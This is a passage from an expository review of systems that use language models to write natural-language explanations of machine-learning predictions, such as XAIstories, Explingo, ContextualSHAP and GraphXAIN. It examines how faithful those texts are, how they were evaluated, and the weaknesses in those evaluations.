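Martens and colleagues built XAIstories, one of the first systems of this kind. It has a version for SHAP values, SHAPstories, and one for counterfactuals, CFstories. The SHAPstories prompt describes the dataset, explains SHAP values, and gives the prediction and whether it was correct. GPT-4 has to write a plausible, fluent story about why the model could have made the prediction. The story must cover only the features with the largest SHAP values, end with a summary and be at most eight sentences long. The prompt ends with a table of all the features, their values and their SHAP values.

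Using the word "plausible" in such a prompt is risky because it comes close to telling the language model to make up a mechanism. In one published story about a pupil predicted to fail mathematics, GPT-4 mentions the pupil's poor health, "which could be affecting their ability to focus on academics". The data include a low health score but nothing about focus, so GPT-4 made up this mechanism.

Martens and colleagues tested the stories in four surveys. They recruited the lay readers for the first two through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and the data scientists through their own contacts. The sample sizes exclude incomplete or careless responses.

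| Readers | Sample | What they did | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay readers | 82 | Explained misclassified images themselves, then compared their explanation with a CFstory | 75.4% of answers rated the story at least as convincing |
| Lay readers | 66 | Judged SHAPstories without seeing SHAP values | Convincing in 93.2% of cases |
| Data scientists | 36 | Judged SHAPstories beside the SHAP values and a plot | Convincing in 77.8% of cases |
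| Lay readers | 68 | Answered questions about credit decisions using SHAPstories and SHAP plots | More correct answers with stories on all three questions about the model, though one of the differences was not statistically significant |

The best known result is 93.2%. Participants read a list of the features and a story, then answered yes or no to the question "Do you think this story provides a convincing interpretation of the model's prediction?" They had no SHAP values to compare the story with, so the survey measured plausibility, and a story that got the direction of every feature's effect wrong could have passed. The data scientists, who did have the values, found the stories convincing less often, though their training may also have made them harder to convince. Five of them objected that the stories made assumptions that weren't necessarily correct.

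The participants also rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the stories were easy to interpret, made them more confident in their understanding, helped them understand the prediction faster, and were a valuable addition they would like to use. Among lay readers, 92.4% agreed that the stories were easy to interpret and 79.7% that they felt more confident. Only 38.9% of the data scientists felt more confident themselves, but 91.7% thought the stories would help a general audience. Six saw little added value because the plot already contained the same information.

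The image survey is weaker evidence for the stories than it appears, because its results were compared with too low a baseline. Each participant wrote a two-line explanation for each of six images, then decided whether their own explanation was more convincing, the story was, or the two were similar. Martens and colleagues counted the last two answers together as a success and compared the total with 50%, but random choice among three answers would produce a "success" two-thirds of the time. For the lighthouse that a classifier mistook for a missile, each answer received 33.3%, and they still report this as statistically significant support for the story. Stories written without the counterfactual scored 66.8%, almost exactly the random rate. The full stories did better. Averaged over the six images, participants preferred the story in about 39% of answers and their own explanation in about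 25%.

Martens and colleagues also claim a large gain in speed, because participants took an average of 68 seconds to write an explanation and 5 seconds to evaluate a story. This compares writing with reading, so it shows that the system saves work for people who write explanations, but not that readers understand the prediction sooner. In the fourth survey, people took about 10.6% longer to answer when they had a story instead of a plot.

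In the journal version of the paper, Martens and colleagues also report an experiment with tabular data in which over 78% of a general audience found CFstories convincing.

The fourth survey is the most useful because its first three questions had correct answers. Participants played a bank employee reviewing a model's credit decisions. They answered each question twice, once using a story about one applicant and once using a plot about another.

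| Question | Correct with story | Correct with plot |
|---|---|---|
| Which one-sentence summary best explains the applicant's rating? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| How would an increase or decrease in two features probably affect the decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Which statement matches the story or plot? | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Would you grant the loan if the bank accepted only applicants with high creditworthiness? | 44.1% | 44.1% |

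For the last question, the figures are the shares of participants whose decision matched the model's. The differences on the first two questions are statistically significant. The first difference is very large, but the question asked readers to pick the best summary, and the prompt had told GPT-4 to end every story with one. Participants given the plot had to summarize it themselves. A ready-made summary helps a busy reader, but this result doesn't show that stories improve understanding by 50 percentage points in general.

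The second question is about changed inputs, which SHAP values don't cover. A reader who answers that a shorter loan would lower the risk will often be right, but that answer relies partly on common sense about loans.

### Explingo

Explingo, a system by Zytek and colleagues, has a Narrator that writes the texts and a Grader that scores them, both using GPT-4o. To use Explingo on a new model, a bank would write about five sample texts in its preferred style for the Narrator to imitate. If a text scores too low, the system can show the reader the ordinary SHAP chart instead.

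The Grader gives four scores. Accuracy (A) is 1 if everything in the text agrees with the SHAP explanation and 0 otherwise. Completeness (C) is 2 if the text includes every feature with its value and direction, 1 if it covers every feature but leaves out some values or directions, and 0 if a feature is missing. Fluency (F) runs from 0 to 4 and measures how closely the style matches the samples. Conciseness (S) also runs from 0 to 4, but a formula calculates it from the number of words L, the number of features n and a chosen limit on words per feature, m:

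$$S = \begin{cases} 4 & \text{if } L \le nm \\ 4\left(2 - \dfrac{L}{nm}\right) & \text{if } nm < L < 2nm \\ 0 & \text{if } L \ge 2nm \end{cases}$$

The total is 4A + 2C + F + S, so each score contributes up to 4 points out of 16. The invented letter above has 71 words for four features. With a limit of 15 words per feature, its conciseness is 4 × (2 − 71/60), or about 3.3. It gets all 4 points for accuracy if the Grader overlooks the word "low", but only 2 for completeness, because it leaves out the values "unknown" and "critical". Leaving them out probably makes the letter better, so banks may want to change the scoring rules.

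To test the Grader, Zytek and colleagues wrote 50 texts for accuracy and 50 for completeness, some with deliberate faults, and labelled them by hand. At first the Grader often failed to notice when a text gave the right numbers but the wrong direction, and it marked texts as inaccurate when they had only left something out. The researchers rewrote its instructions until it agreed with the labels 96% of the time on both scores. They used the same texts to improve the instructions and to measure agreement, so agreement on new texts may well be lower.

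The main experiment produced 2,197 texts about house prices, poisonous mushrooms, malware in PDF files and pupils' exam results. The researchers varied the number of sample texts in the prompt. Some samples were hand-written, while others were "bootstrapped", meaning the system generated them and kept only those with perfect or near-perfect grades. These are the average scores, each scaled to a maximum of 4.

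| Samples in the prompt | Accuracy | Completeness | Fluency | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 |
| 1 hand-written | 3.29 | 3.51 | 3.62 | 3.75 |
| 5 hand-written | 3.11 | 3.29 | 3.64 | 3.67 |
| 1 hand-written, 3 bootstrapped | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.73 |
| 5 hand-written, 5 bootstrapped | 3.38 | 3.42 | 3.91 | 3.98 |

Without samples, the Grader rated every text accurate, but the texts were long and in the wrong style. One hand-written sample fixed the style but lowered accuracy to 3.29, meaning the Grader rejected about 18% of the texts. Zytek and colleagues suggest that extra samples make the task more complicated and that the Narrator may copy faults from them. Style instructions without samples lowered accuracy only slightly, to 3.91 when the prompt specified text "as natural as possible".

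The Grader may have caused part of this fall in accuracy. One set of malware texts scored 0 for accuracy in both settings that the paper reports separately. The sample texts from this set used phrases like "the large metadata size", and the Grader had no information about what size is normal, so it may have marked every such phrase as an error. The Grader also rejected a correct text about a mushroom. Zytek and colleagues speculate that GPT-4o was being cautious about poison.

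They recommend mixing one hand-written sample with one or three bootstrapped ones, because these settings had the highest totals. The evidence for this is weak. If one of the nine datasets scored 0 in both settings, an average that counts all nine equally can't exceed 3.56, but the paper reports 3.80. Averaging the separate results gives about 3.21, slightly below the score for a single hand-written sample. The reported average probably leaves out some of the difficult texts. Bootstrapped samples also have an advantage because the Grader both selects them and scores the results.

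With three samples, Mistral-7B, a much smaller language model, scored 3.91 for fluency but only 0.98 for accuracy. A bank that judged its text generator by how well the letters read would have no reason to suspect that they were inaccurate.

### Description and narrative

The template's output is a description: it lists the features and their effects. A narrative connects them. Cedro and Martens argue that most text explanations are descriptions, and that descriptions leave readers to work out for themselves how the facts fit together. A narrative, in their account, has a continuous structure with a beginning, middle and end, links causes to effects, reads fluently and uses a varied vocabulary. For the loan, a narrative might read:

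> You asked to borrow for 48 months, which raised the estimate well above its starting point. Your account balance raised it further. Your savings and credit history then lowered it slightly, but it ended at 56%, above our limit.

Every number and direction here agrees with the table, but "higher still" and "then" wrongly suggest that the model looked at the duration first and the savings later. A Shapley value is an average over every possible order. Cedro and Martens's sample narrative has the same problem. In it, the model "starts by looking at" the requested amount, and the effect of renting comes by "building on" the effect of age. A story needs a sequence of events, which a SHAP table doesn't contain. A writer can avoid implying a sequence by comparing the sizes of the effects, as in "the balance mattered too, but less".

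Cedro and Martens propose seven automatic measures to distinguish narratives from descriptions. They start from perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Low perplexity is a poor sign of quality on its own, because repetitive text is easy to predict. Their continuous structure rate shuffles the sentences and measures how much the perplexity rises:

$$\text{CSR} = \frac{\text{PPL}_{\text{shuffled}} - \text{PPL}_{\text{ordered}}}{\text{PPL}_{\text{ordered}}}$$

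In their credit example, shuffling raised the narrative's perplexity from 15.10 to 22.89, an increase of 52%. The description's perplexity rose by 40%, as one would expect if the order of a list matters less. A second measure, the fluency-diversity rate, rewards text that is predictable but not repetitive. Dist₂ is the share of two-word sequences in the text that are distinct:

$$\text{FDR} = \frac{(\text{Dist}_2)^2}{\ln(\text{PPL})}$$

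The other five measures track how perplexity falls as the language model reads more of the text. Cedro and Martens fit the curve y(x) = A·rˣ + C, where x is the number of sentences read so far. C is the level at which perplexity settles, A is the amount it falls, and a smaller r means it falls faster. They then divide r by the square of a property that narratives should have more of.

| Measure | More narrative if | Description | Narrative |
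|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous structure rate | Higher | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Fluency-diversity rate | Higher | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| r, adjusted for distinct word pairs | Lower | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| r, adjusted for connectives such as "although" | Lower | 25.10 | 16.55 |
| r, adjusted for causal phrases such as "as a result" | Lower | Undefined | 222.57 |
| r, adjusted for distinct words | Lower | 0.80 | 0.37 |
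| r, adjusted for verbs | Lower | 17.58 | 13.87 |

The undefined entry is a division by zero, because the description contains no causal phrases.

Cedro and Martens compared seven ways of writing the texts on six datasets, with 30 predictions from each. Texts from XAIstories generally ranked highest and templates lowest. Adding four rules for writing narratives to the prompt noticeably changed Explingo's texts but hardly changed those from XAIstories, whose prompt already asked for a story. The ranking partly reflects the scoring method, because TalkToModel and the original Explingo write only one sentence, and Cedro and Martens ranked them last on the measures that can't be applied to a single sentence, which were most of them.

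Cedro and Martens wrote a meaningless text, full of phrases like "the outcome is what it is", to show that empty writing can easily score well on older measures. It matched or beat the real narrative on most counts of varied words, verbs and connectives. Their own measures can have the same problem. The fluency-diversity rate calculated from their figures for this text is 0.31, the same as the narrative's.

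More importantly, none of the seven measures uses the SHAP values, so a narrative that reversed the direction of every feature's effect would score about the same as a correct one. XAIstories, which scored best, also produced the text that made the tenant's large loan request sound like a good sign. Cedro and Martens leave it to future studies to test whether people understand higher-scoring texts better.

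### What newer systems add to the prompt

Recent systems give the language model more background so that it has to infer less. ContextualSHAP, an add-on to the standard SHAP software, lets a developer supply readable feature names, feature descriptions and a note on the predictive model's purpose. The developer also chooses the language of the text and whether it is for a general reader or an expert. The prompt contains a table of SHAP values and an image of the SHAP plot. Fixed instructions, which Dwiyanti and colleagues call a guard prompt, define the symbols in the plot and state that a prediction isn't a diagnosis.

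The ContextualSHAP paper tests its method on a model that predicts liver disease from blood tests. Five lay readers and two doctors saw a SHAP plot alone, a plot with text written in response to a bare request to explain it, and a plot with ContextualSHAP text. They rated how well they understood each version from 1 to 5.

| Version | Lay readers | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Plot alone | 1.55 | 3.25 |
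| Plot with generic text | 2.64 | 3.90 |
| Plot with ContextualSHAP text | 3.28 | 4.20 |

The lay readers felt the context helped them a lot, and some valued having the text in their own language. The doctors could already read the plot and preferred something short. Seven people are too few for firm conclusions, and readers can feel that they understand an explanation when they don't.

The context added to ContextualSHAP's text can also mislead patients. One patient had a high level of GGT, an enzyme related to the liver and bile ducts, with a SHAP value of +0.20. The text gave both numbers correctly but added that the high level was "possibly due to alcohol use". This is medically reasonable, since alcohol can raise GGT. But the dataset contains only laboratory results and demographic information, so the model had no data on the patient's drinking. A patient could easily believe that the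 system had detected alcohol use.

Readers find bare numbers hard to use. The basic trade-off in writing from tables is that general knowledge makes the numbers meaningful, but nobody can check that knowledge against the table. Zytek and colleagues would like future systems to add more of it. They suggest that if a model values a house more highly because it dates from 1930, the text could add that buyers in that market pay more for the better materials and history of older houses. This might help an estate agent understand an unexpected pattern, but the pattern might equally be an accident in the data, and the text would read the same in both cases.

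Context is much safer when it comes from the prompt. If the prompt gives the average loan term of approved applicants, for example, anyone with the prompt can check a sentence that uses it. Zytek and colleagues propose supplying averages or fuller statistics for this reason, after words like "larger" confused their Grader. A bank could allow comparisons that come from the prompt and forbid explanations of why a feature had its effect. This would make the letter a little drier, but the bank could defend every sentence in it.

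Another approach is to give the language model more information about the model being explained. *Generative Explainability for Next-Generation Networks* (Rezaei, Ayoub and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that estimates signal quality in optical communication networks. The prompt includes data on how features interact as well as the usual SHAP values. Human evaluators rated the texts 12.2% higher for usefulness and 6.2% higher for scope than texts from a simple prompt with SHAP values alone, and correctness was 97.5%. The new prompt was also more carefully structured than the simple one, so the interaction data may not account for all of the improvement.

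For the refused loan, such data would let the program mention in its letter the interaction between duration and balance, which the ordinary table doesn't show. But a credit model with 17 features has 136 pairs of features, so the program again has to choose a few to mention, and some of those it omits may matter to the applicant.

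## Writing text from heatmaps, plots, counterfactuals and graphs

A table of SHAP values can go straight into a prompt because it is already text, but for heatmaps and plots developers use one of two routes. On the image route, they give the picture to a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. On the data route, a program puts the numbers used to draw the picture into a language model's prompt instead of the picture.

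For the refused loan, a model could probably write a sensible letter from either the bar chart or the underlying numbers. A vision-language model given the chart could tell that duration has the longest bar. But it might put savings (−0.05) and credit history (−0.04) in the wrong order, because their bars are almost the same length, and it would have to estimate their values from the axis. Using the numbers avoids both problems. The choice is harder with photographs, because the position of a highlighted area matters and is difficult to express in numbers.

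### The image route

*LangXAI* (Nguyen, Clement and colleagues, 2024) explains the outputs of vision models that name what a picture shows, find objects in it, or assign every pixel to a category. The user uploads a picture and chooses a heatmap method. GPT-4 Vision then receives the picture, the heatmap as an image, the vision model's prediction and the correct answer. It is prompted to identify the highlighted areas, check whether they fit the prediction, and compare the prediction with the correct answer. If the prediction is wrong, the text can suggest that the background or another object caused the error.

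The photograph and the correct answer make it hard to tell where the text comes from. GPT-4 Vision can recognise most objects, so it could write "the model focused on the bird's beak" from the photograph, whatever the heatmap highlights. The correct answer also reveals whether there is a mistake to explain, but in ordinary use nobody would have that answer yet.

An expert labelled five examples for each task, and the generated texts were compared with the expert's. The average BERTScore, which compares the meanings of the words in two texts, was about 0.9 out of 1. BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, was only 0.26 to 0.30. Nguyen and colleagues take the high BERTScore as evidence that the system interprets the pictures much as an expert would. But two texts about the same photograph share a lot of vocabulary, so a text that named the wrong highlighted area could still score well. The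 score therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 Vision read the heatmaps correctly. A useful control would be to give it the heatmap of a different photograph and see whether the score falls.

Newer systems are surely better at reading pictures. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, used GPT-5.6 Sol to write texts from images of finished visualisations, with some added context, for an experiment with 128 people. But no system can recover a number from a picture that doesn't contain it. Software often scales each heatmap to its own largest value, so the same red can mean a strong influence in one picture and a weak one in another. If the picture has no colour scale, the system can only guess from it whether an area strongly influenced the prediction.

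### What a heatmap can and can't support

A classifier labelled a photograph of a lighthouse "missile". Suppose a heatmap for that label is red over a cloud beside the tower and pale everywhere else.

| Sentence in the text | Does the heatmap support it? |
|---|---|
| "The highlighted area covers the cloud beside the tower." | Yes |
| "This area contributed more to the 'missile' label than the sea did." | Yes, if the heatmap method is reliable |
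| "The classifier mistook the cloud for exhaust smoke." | No, because the heatmap doesn't show what the classifier recognised there |
| "It relied on the cloud because missiles leave trails." | No, this is general knowledge about missiles |
| "The classifier ignored the tower." | No, because a pale area may carry information that the classifier also got from elsewhere |
| "Without the cloud, the label would have been different." | No, someone has to change the picture and run the classifier again |

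A heatmap shows where the classifier responded, but not what it recognised there or why that mattered. The red area contains a colour, a texture and an edge against the tower, and the classifier may have responded to any of them. The word "cloud" comes from whoever describes the picture. The last sentence in the table is true, but the evidence for it is the counterfactual, in which blurring the cloud changed the label.

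### The data route

*An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (Nanduri, Hussain and Bui, 2026) generates text explanations for two energy models. One detects faults in a power system from six current and voltage readings, and the other predicts how much energy a building uses. A program computes SHAP and LIME values for each model. Instead of plots, the language model receives the type of model being explained, its prediction, the most important features in order, the direction of each feature's influence and two reliability scores.

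The prompt doesn't quite match these inputs, because it instructs the language model to analyse a "plot" and report the patterns "visible in the plot". If the model has only a list, it must either restate the list or guess what the plot looks like. Nanduri and colleagues report no test of the generated texts, so we don't know how often it guesses.

The reliability scores could mislead readers too. The fault detector's SHAP values have a fidelity of 1.00, but this score only measures whether the values add up to the model's output. The faulty loan table that put balance ahead of duration also adds up to 56%, so it would pass this test. The other score, stability, measures how little the SHAP values change when the input changes slightly. It is more informative here, at 0.998 for the fault detector but only 0.719 for the building model.

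The direction of each contribution also needs careful wording. In one of the paper's examples, the fault detector made a wrong prediction, and the SHAP values added up to a drop in its output from 0.445 to about zero, the code for normal operation. Nanduri and colleagues still write that the contributions seemed to point towards a fault. In the prompt, a phrase like "lowered the estimated chance of a fault" would be much safer than "negative".

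For tables, writing from the numbers instead of the plot loses little, because the position of a bar on the page has no meaning of its own. But even a small heatmap, 224 by 224 pixels, contains 50,176 numbers, so a program has to divide the picture into named areas and summarise the numbers for each, perhaps as "cloud 60%, tower 15%, everything else 25%". This summary leaves out where in the cloud the red lies. If the red runs along the edge of the tower, the tower's outline may have mattered more than the cloud, but a text written from the percentages could not mention this. Sending both the picture and the numbers, as ContextualSHAP does for SHAP plots, keeps more of the information.

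### Heatmaps over words

A heatmap over text is easier to handle because a list of scored words keeps the words in order. In *Saliency Map Verbalization*, Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of turning such scores into sentences. They used BERT, an early language model, to label film reviews as positive or negative and to sort news articles into four topics. Integrated Gradients gave each word a score, which was positive if the word pushed BERT towards its chosen label and negative if it pushed BERT away.

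In the template version, a program finds high-scoring words and short phrases, joins adjacent ones, and inserts them into sentences such as "The words … and … are most important". In the other version, GPT-3.5 receives the whole passage with a score after each word, as in "definitely (0.75) a (0.14) girl (-0.31) movie (0.15)", and has to explain the label briefly. GPT-3.5 mismatched words and scores more often when it received them as separate lists.

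Neither version mentions every word, so Feldhus and colleagues define a text's coverage as the share of the total score that belongs to the words it mentions, ignoring plus and minus signs. In the four-word example the total is 1.35. A text that mentions only "definitely" and "girl" covers 1.06 of that, or 79%.

Ten people with a background in computational linguistics then read the reviews and articles with different kinds of explanation. They guessed which label BERT had assigned and rated each explanation from 1 to 7.

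| Explanation | Reviews: correct guesses | Reviews: ease of understanding | News: correct guesses | News: ease of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 90.8% | 4.35 | 79.8% | 5.02 |
| Template | 87.5% | 4.67 | 79.5% | 4.90 |
| GPT-3.5 | 94.1% | 5.88 | 77.6% | 5.77 |

For the news articles, readers found GPT-3.5's texts the easiest to understand and the most helpful, but they were slightly worse at guessing BERT's chosen topic with them than with a heatmap. The gap was wider for articles that BERT had misclassified, where readers guessed its choice 64.5% of the time with GPT-3.5's texts and 70.2% with heatmaps. These articles are the better test because a reader can't guess BERT's choice just by understanding the article.

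GPT-3.5's texts did better on the reviews, perhaps partly because they revealed BERT's label. The prompt included the label, and although the researchers deleted it and its close synonyms from the finished texts, a phrase like "the reviewer enjoyed these aspects of the movie" still makes it obvious. The study also had no group without explanations. A reader who ignored every explanation and always chose the true label would have scored 75% on the reviews, since BERT had mislabelled a quarter of the sample.

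GPT-3.5 also made mistakes that the template couldn't. It turned a reviewer's "good premise" into "bad premise", and it called two of the lowest-scoring words in a business article important. It interpreted negative scores correctly in every news text but in only 72.5% of the review texts. Feldhus and colleagues suggest that the label "negative sentiment" led to these misinterpretations, which is plausible because a word like "awful" gets a positive score in a negative review.

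Feldhus and colleagues also trained another language model to predict BERT's label from the explanations alone. On news articles, it was right 91.9% of the time with template texts and 69.2% with GPT-3.5's. These figures may not be comparable, because the template results probably come from a larger and easier set of articles. The GPT-3.5 results correspond to whole numbers of articles out of the 120 chosen for the human study, nearly half of which BERT had mislabelled, but the template results don't.

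### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation is the easiest kind to put into words because it consists of two inputs and the model's output for each. The bank here decides by the model's estimate, so if it changes only the loan term to 24 months and the predicted risk falls below 50%, it can write "had the loan run 24 months, it would have been granted."

The two runs show that the output changed, but not why the model responds to duration, so they don't support the explanation "because long loans are risky". They also don't support "you need to shorten the loan to 24 months", since a 30-month loan or a healthier balance might also have been enough.

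Language models tend to add unsupported reasons after stating the change. *GraphXAIN* (Cedro and Martens, 2024) reprints an example from a system by Giorgi and colleagues. The text explains a model that sorts research papers into fields using the citations between them. The model had classed one paper as "Theory", and that paper had links to another theory paper and to a paper on case-based reasoning. Removing the link to the case-based paper changed the label to "Case-based", the opposite of what most people would expect. The text reports this correctly. The source contained no reason for the change, but the text attributes it partly to the "reduced influence" of theory papers, which contradicts the source because the link to the theory paper was still there.

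### Graphs

A graph neural network makes predictions about items from their own features and their links to other items. GNNExplainer, a common way to explain such models, returns the most influential links as a small graph and gives each feature an importance score. Cedro and Martens's system, GraphXAIN, turns the graph and scores into a narrative.

They tried it on two datasets. In the first, 400 basketball players are linked by their Twitter interactions, and the model predicts whether a player earns more than the median salary. In the second, 1,000 films are linked by shared actors, and the model predicts a film's rating. A program puts the importance scores, the features of the player or film, the strength of its links, its neighbours' labels and the prediction into a prompt. The prompt also includes percentiles, so GPT-4o has a basis for words such as "high". GPT-4o then writes a story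 limited to the most important features.

The prompt asks GPT-4o to suggest why each feature contributed "in a certain direction" and to bring in outside knowledge. But GNNExplainer's scores indicate only how much a feature mattered, not whether it raised or lowered the prediction. GPT-4o therefore has to guess the direction, and the published examples suggest that it bases its guess on the prediction. For a small forward with a predicted high salary, GPT-4o wrote that small forwards "often command higher salaries". For another small forward, with a predicted low salary, it wrote that the position is "less frequently associated with a high salary". Each text sounds reasonable on its own, but the two contradict each other.

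The first of these texts also omits the feature with the highest importance score (whether the player is a power forward-centre), even though the instruction in the prompt was to start with the most important feature.

Twenty machine-learning researchers and practitioners compared GNNExplainer's output, the narrative, and the two together by rating their agreement with eight statements from 1 to 5. The narrative alone scored significantly higher than GNNExplainer's output on four statements, including those on being understandable (4.3 versus 3.3) and being suitable for communicating predictions (3.8 versus 2.8). The difference in trust was not significant. The combination scored higher than GNNExplainer's output on all eight, and 19 of the 20 participants called the narratives a useful addition. The ratings did not measure whether participants had understood the model correctly, so the contradictory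 guesses about small forwards would have lowered the scores only if someone noticed them.

### Forecasts

A forecasting model outputs a series of future values, which makes it hard to say what the text should explain. *XForecast* (Aksu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) first splits the past values wherever the slope changes. A program calculates the trend, average, spread and repeating pattern of each segment and inserts them into a template. A language model summarises these descriptions, then writes a short analysis of the whole series. A final prompt adds the forecast and a preliminary analysis of which past values influenced it most. The language model must then explain the forecast in two or three sentences without specific numbers.

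Aksu and colleagues test the texts by simulatability, or how well a reader can use an explanation to predict what the model will do. GPT-4, acting as the reader, receives the past values and the text and predicts the model's forecast. The score measures how far off the prediction is. A second test is meant to catch texts that fit only one example. GPT-4 writes a program that generates a new series to fit the text, the forecasting model runs on that series, and GPT-4 predicts the result using the original text.

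The error in these tests runs from 0 to 2. The table averages the published results over five forecasting models and three datasets.

| Text given to GPT-4 | Error on the original series | Error on a new series |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Written about a random forecast | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Written about the real forecast | 0.37 | 0.19 |

The correct texts helped most, but on the original series, texts about a random forecast produced about two-thirds as much improvement. Aksu and colleagues think this is because their system is designed to write texts that help with forecasting. If so, much of the benefit comes from the description of past values, which doesn't depend on the model being explained.

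The texts also describe the forecast, so a reader told that it levels off can draw a flat line without knowing why the model produced it. In the loan example, this would be like testing whether a letter helps the applicant guess the decision when the letter begins with "we refuse". The second test is harder to pass this way because it uses a new series, but GPT-4 designs that series so that its ending also fits the text.

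Aksu and colleagues chose GPT-4 to predict the forecasts because it benefited from good explanations. Llama-3 predicted the forecasts better than GPT-4 when neither had a text, but the texts hardly helped Llama-3 and sometimes made its predictions worse. Choosing GPT-4 makes sense for comparing texts, but the scores don't show how much readers in general would gain from them.

The scores were also tested with people, on 20 examples where both tests agreed. Participants drew forecasts before and after reading each text. Their accuracy improved by 5% with texts the tests had classed as useful and fell by 11% with the others. So the scores do track whether a text helps people forecast, at least when both tests agree.

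### Labels for the units inside a network

Prediction can also test text about the inside of a network. A neural network consists of many small units, and each unit produces a number, called its activation, for every word the network processes. To label a unit, a program collects passages that activate it strongly and records the activation at each word. A language model then suggests what the words with the highest activations have in common, for instance "words about borrowing". In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label the units of GPT-2 this way.

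To score the label, a language model uses only the label and some passages to predict the activation at each word, and a program calculates the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Suppose the four words "the loan was late" produce activations of 0, 8, 0 and 3, and the predictions are 0, 9, 1 and 0. The correlation is 0.90, although the label misses the response to "late". Most of the labels that Bills and colleagues generated scored poorly. Even a high-scoring label describes only when the unit is active, not what the rest of the network does with its activation.

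## Measuring whether the text matches its source

Anyone who has the SHAP table can check one loan letter by hand, but a bank that sends thousands needs to automate the check. A simple program can compare numbers but can't match a phrase like "your savings helped a little" to the −0.05 in the table. Automatic checks therefore use a language model, either to turn the text back into numbers that a program can compare or to score the text directly.

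### Turning the text back into a table

In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens check a text against its source by converting it back into structured data. One language model writes a text of about ten sentences from a table of the four features with the largest SHAP values. A second language model then receives the text, a description of the dataset and a list of all its features, but no SHAP values. For each feature in the text, it records the stated value, whether the feature raised or lowered the output, its rank by importance, and any reason given for the effect. It leaves the value or reason blank if the text doesn't give one. An ordinary program then compares the values, directions and ranks with the table.

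The second model works without the SHAP values because it could otherwise copy the right answer from the table instead of recording what is in the text.

The program calculates three scores, for values, signs and ranks, with the same formula:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{items that the text states correctly}}{\text{items that the text states}}$$

Suppose the bank's language model had written this to the refused applicant:

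> The 48-month term raised your estimated risk most, followed by your unknown savings and the 0 to 200 marks in your account. Your credit history raised it slightly.

The comparison with the SHAP table looks like this.

| Feature | Value in the text | Direction in the text | Direction in the table | Rank in the text | Rank in the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan duration | 48 months (correct) | Raised | Raised | 1 | 1 |
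| Savings | Unknown (correct) | Raised | Lowered | 2 | 3 |
| Account balance | 0 to 200 marks (correct) | Raised | Raised | 3 | 2 |
| Credit history | None given | Raised | Lowered | 4 | 4 |

Value accuracy is 3/3 because the blank for credit history doesn't count. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues chose this rule so that texts could score well without being full of numbers. Sign accuracy and rank accuracy are both 2/4.

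Rank accuracy penalizes small ordering mistakes heavily. This text has only one pair of features in the wrong order, but that makes two ranks wrong. The researchers suggest Kendall's tau as an alternative, which compares pairs of features instead of individual ranks. Five of the six pairs are in the right order and one isn't, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67, on a scale from −1 to 1.

The formula is also too lenient because it skips any feature that isn't in the data. If the letter ended with "your frequent changes of address also counted against you", and the bank had no data on addresses, all three scores would stay the same.

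### Completeness

Now delete savings and credit history from the letter:

> The 48-month term raised your estimated risk most, followed by the 0 to 200 marks in your account.

All three scores are now 2/2, or 100%. Deleting the false statements made the letter more accurate, but it also removed both features that had helped the applicant. A letter with a single correct statement would also score 100%, so a developer who optimised only for these scores could end up with very short letters. Completeness needs its own score, as it has in Explingo's Grader.

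The simplest such score is the share of features that the text mentions, which is 2/4 here. Weighting each feature by the size of its SHAP value, as Feldhus and colleagues did for words in a heatmap, gives 0.35/0.44, or 80%. This score is high even though the letter omits both favorable features. Scoring the two directions separately would be more informative, since the letter covers 100% of what raised the estimate and 0% of what lowered it.

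The result also depends on which table the program counts from. The generator in *How good is my story?* receives only four features, so a text that covers all four is complete when checked against the prompt, even though the model being explained may use many more. A program that counts from the prompt can't detect the omission of features that the selection step left out.

Van den Bulck and colleagues measure feature coverage separately from faithfulness, and their results support doing so. When the prompt disclosed a protected attribute such as sex or race, language models gave less explanation to some groups that have historically faced discrimination, or described them more negatively. Leaving the attribute out of the prompt mostly fixed this, but switching to a more faithful language model wasn't enough.

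### Error rates, and how far to trust them

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried their method on random forests trained on three datasets: German credit applications, pupils' exam results, and football matches, where the model predicts whether a team will win the man-of-the-match award. They chose 20 predictions from each dataset. Four language models from 2024 and the researchers each wrote a text about every prediction. GPT-4o did all the extraction. The table gives the lowest and highest averages from four runs.

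| Writer | Rank accuracy | Sign accuracy | Value accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.4–97.5% | 98.3–98.7% | 96.2–98.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.9–90.8% | 98.3–98.8% | 98.2–98.4% |
| Mistral Large | 83.8–86.7% | 98.3–99.6% | 98.1–98.9% |
| Llama-3 70B | 82.0–82.9% | 96.2% | 99.4–100% |
| The researchers | 93.6–96.6% | 97.1–97.5% | 93.3–95.4% |

Ranks were clearly the hardest part. Since swapping two features produces two rank errors, a rank accuracy of 85% could mean that about three texts in ten contained one swap. Some errors may also come from vague wording, because a text can discuss four features without making their order clear.

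A shorter prompt with the same data but less guidance lowered rank accuracy by 13 to 19 percentage points and sign accuracy by 6 to 19 points. Value accuracy changed by at most 5 points.

The researchers' own texts had the lowest value accuracy, perhaps because their instructions were to avoid exact decimals and the program accepts only exact matches. They wrote their texts only once, so the three-point range in their rank accuracy must come from the extraction. Small differences between writers in this table therefore mean very little.

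To test the extraction, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues shuffled the SHAP values among the four features before giving the table to GPT-4o. The resulting 60 texts were wrong about the original table, and the method flagged all of them for at least one wrong rank or sign. It also flagged 8 of the 60 texts that the researchers had written. On inspection, 7 of those contained mistakes or ambiguous wording, and 1 was a false alarm.

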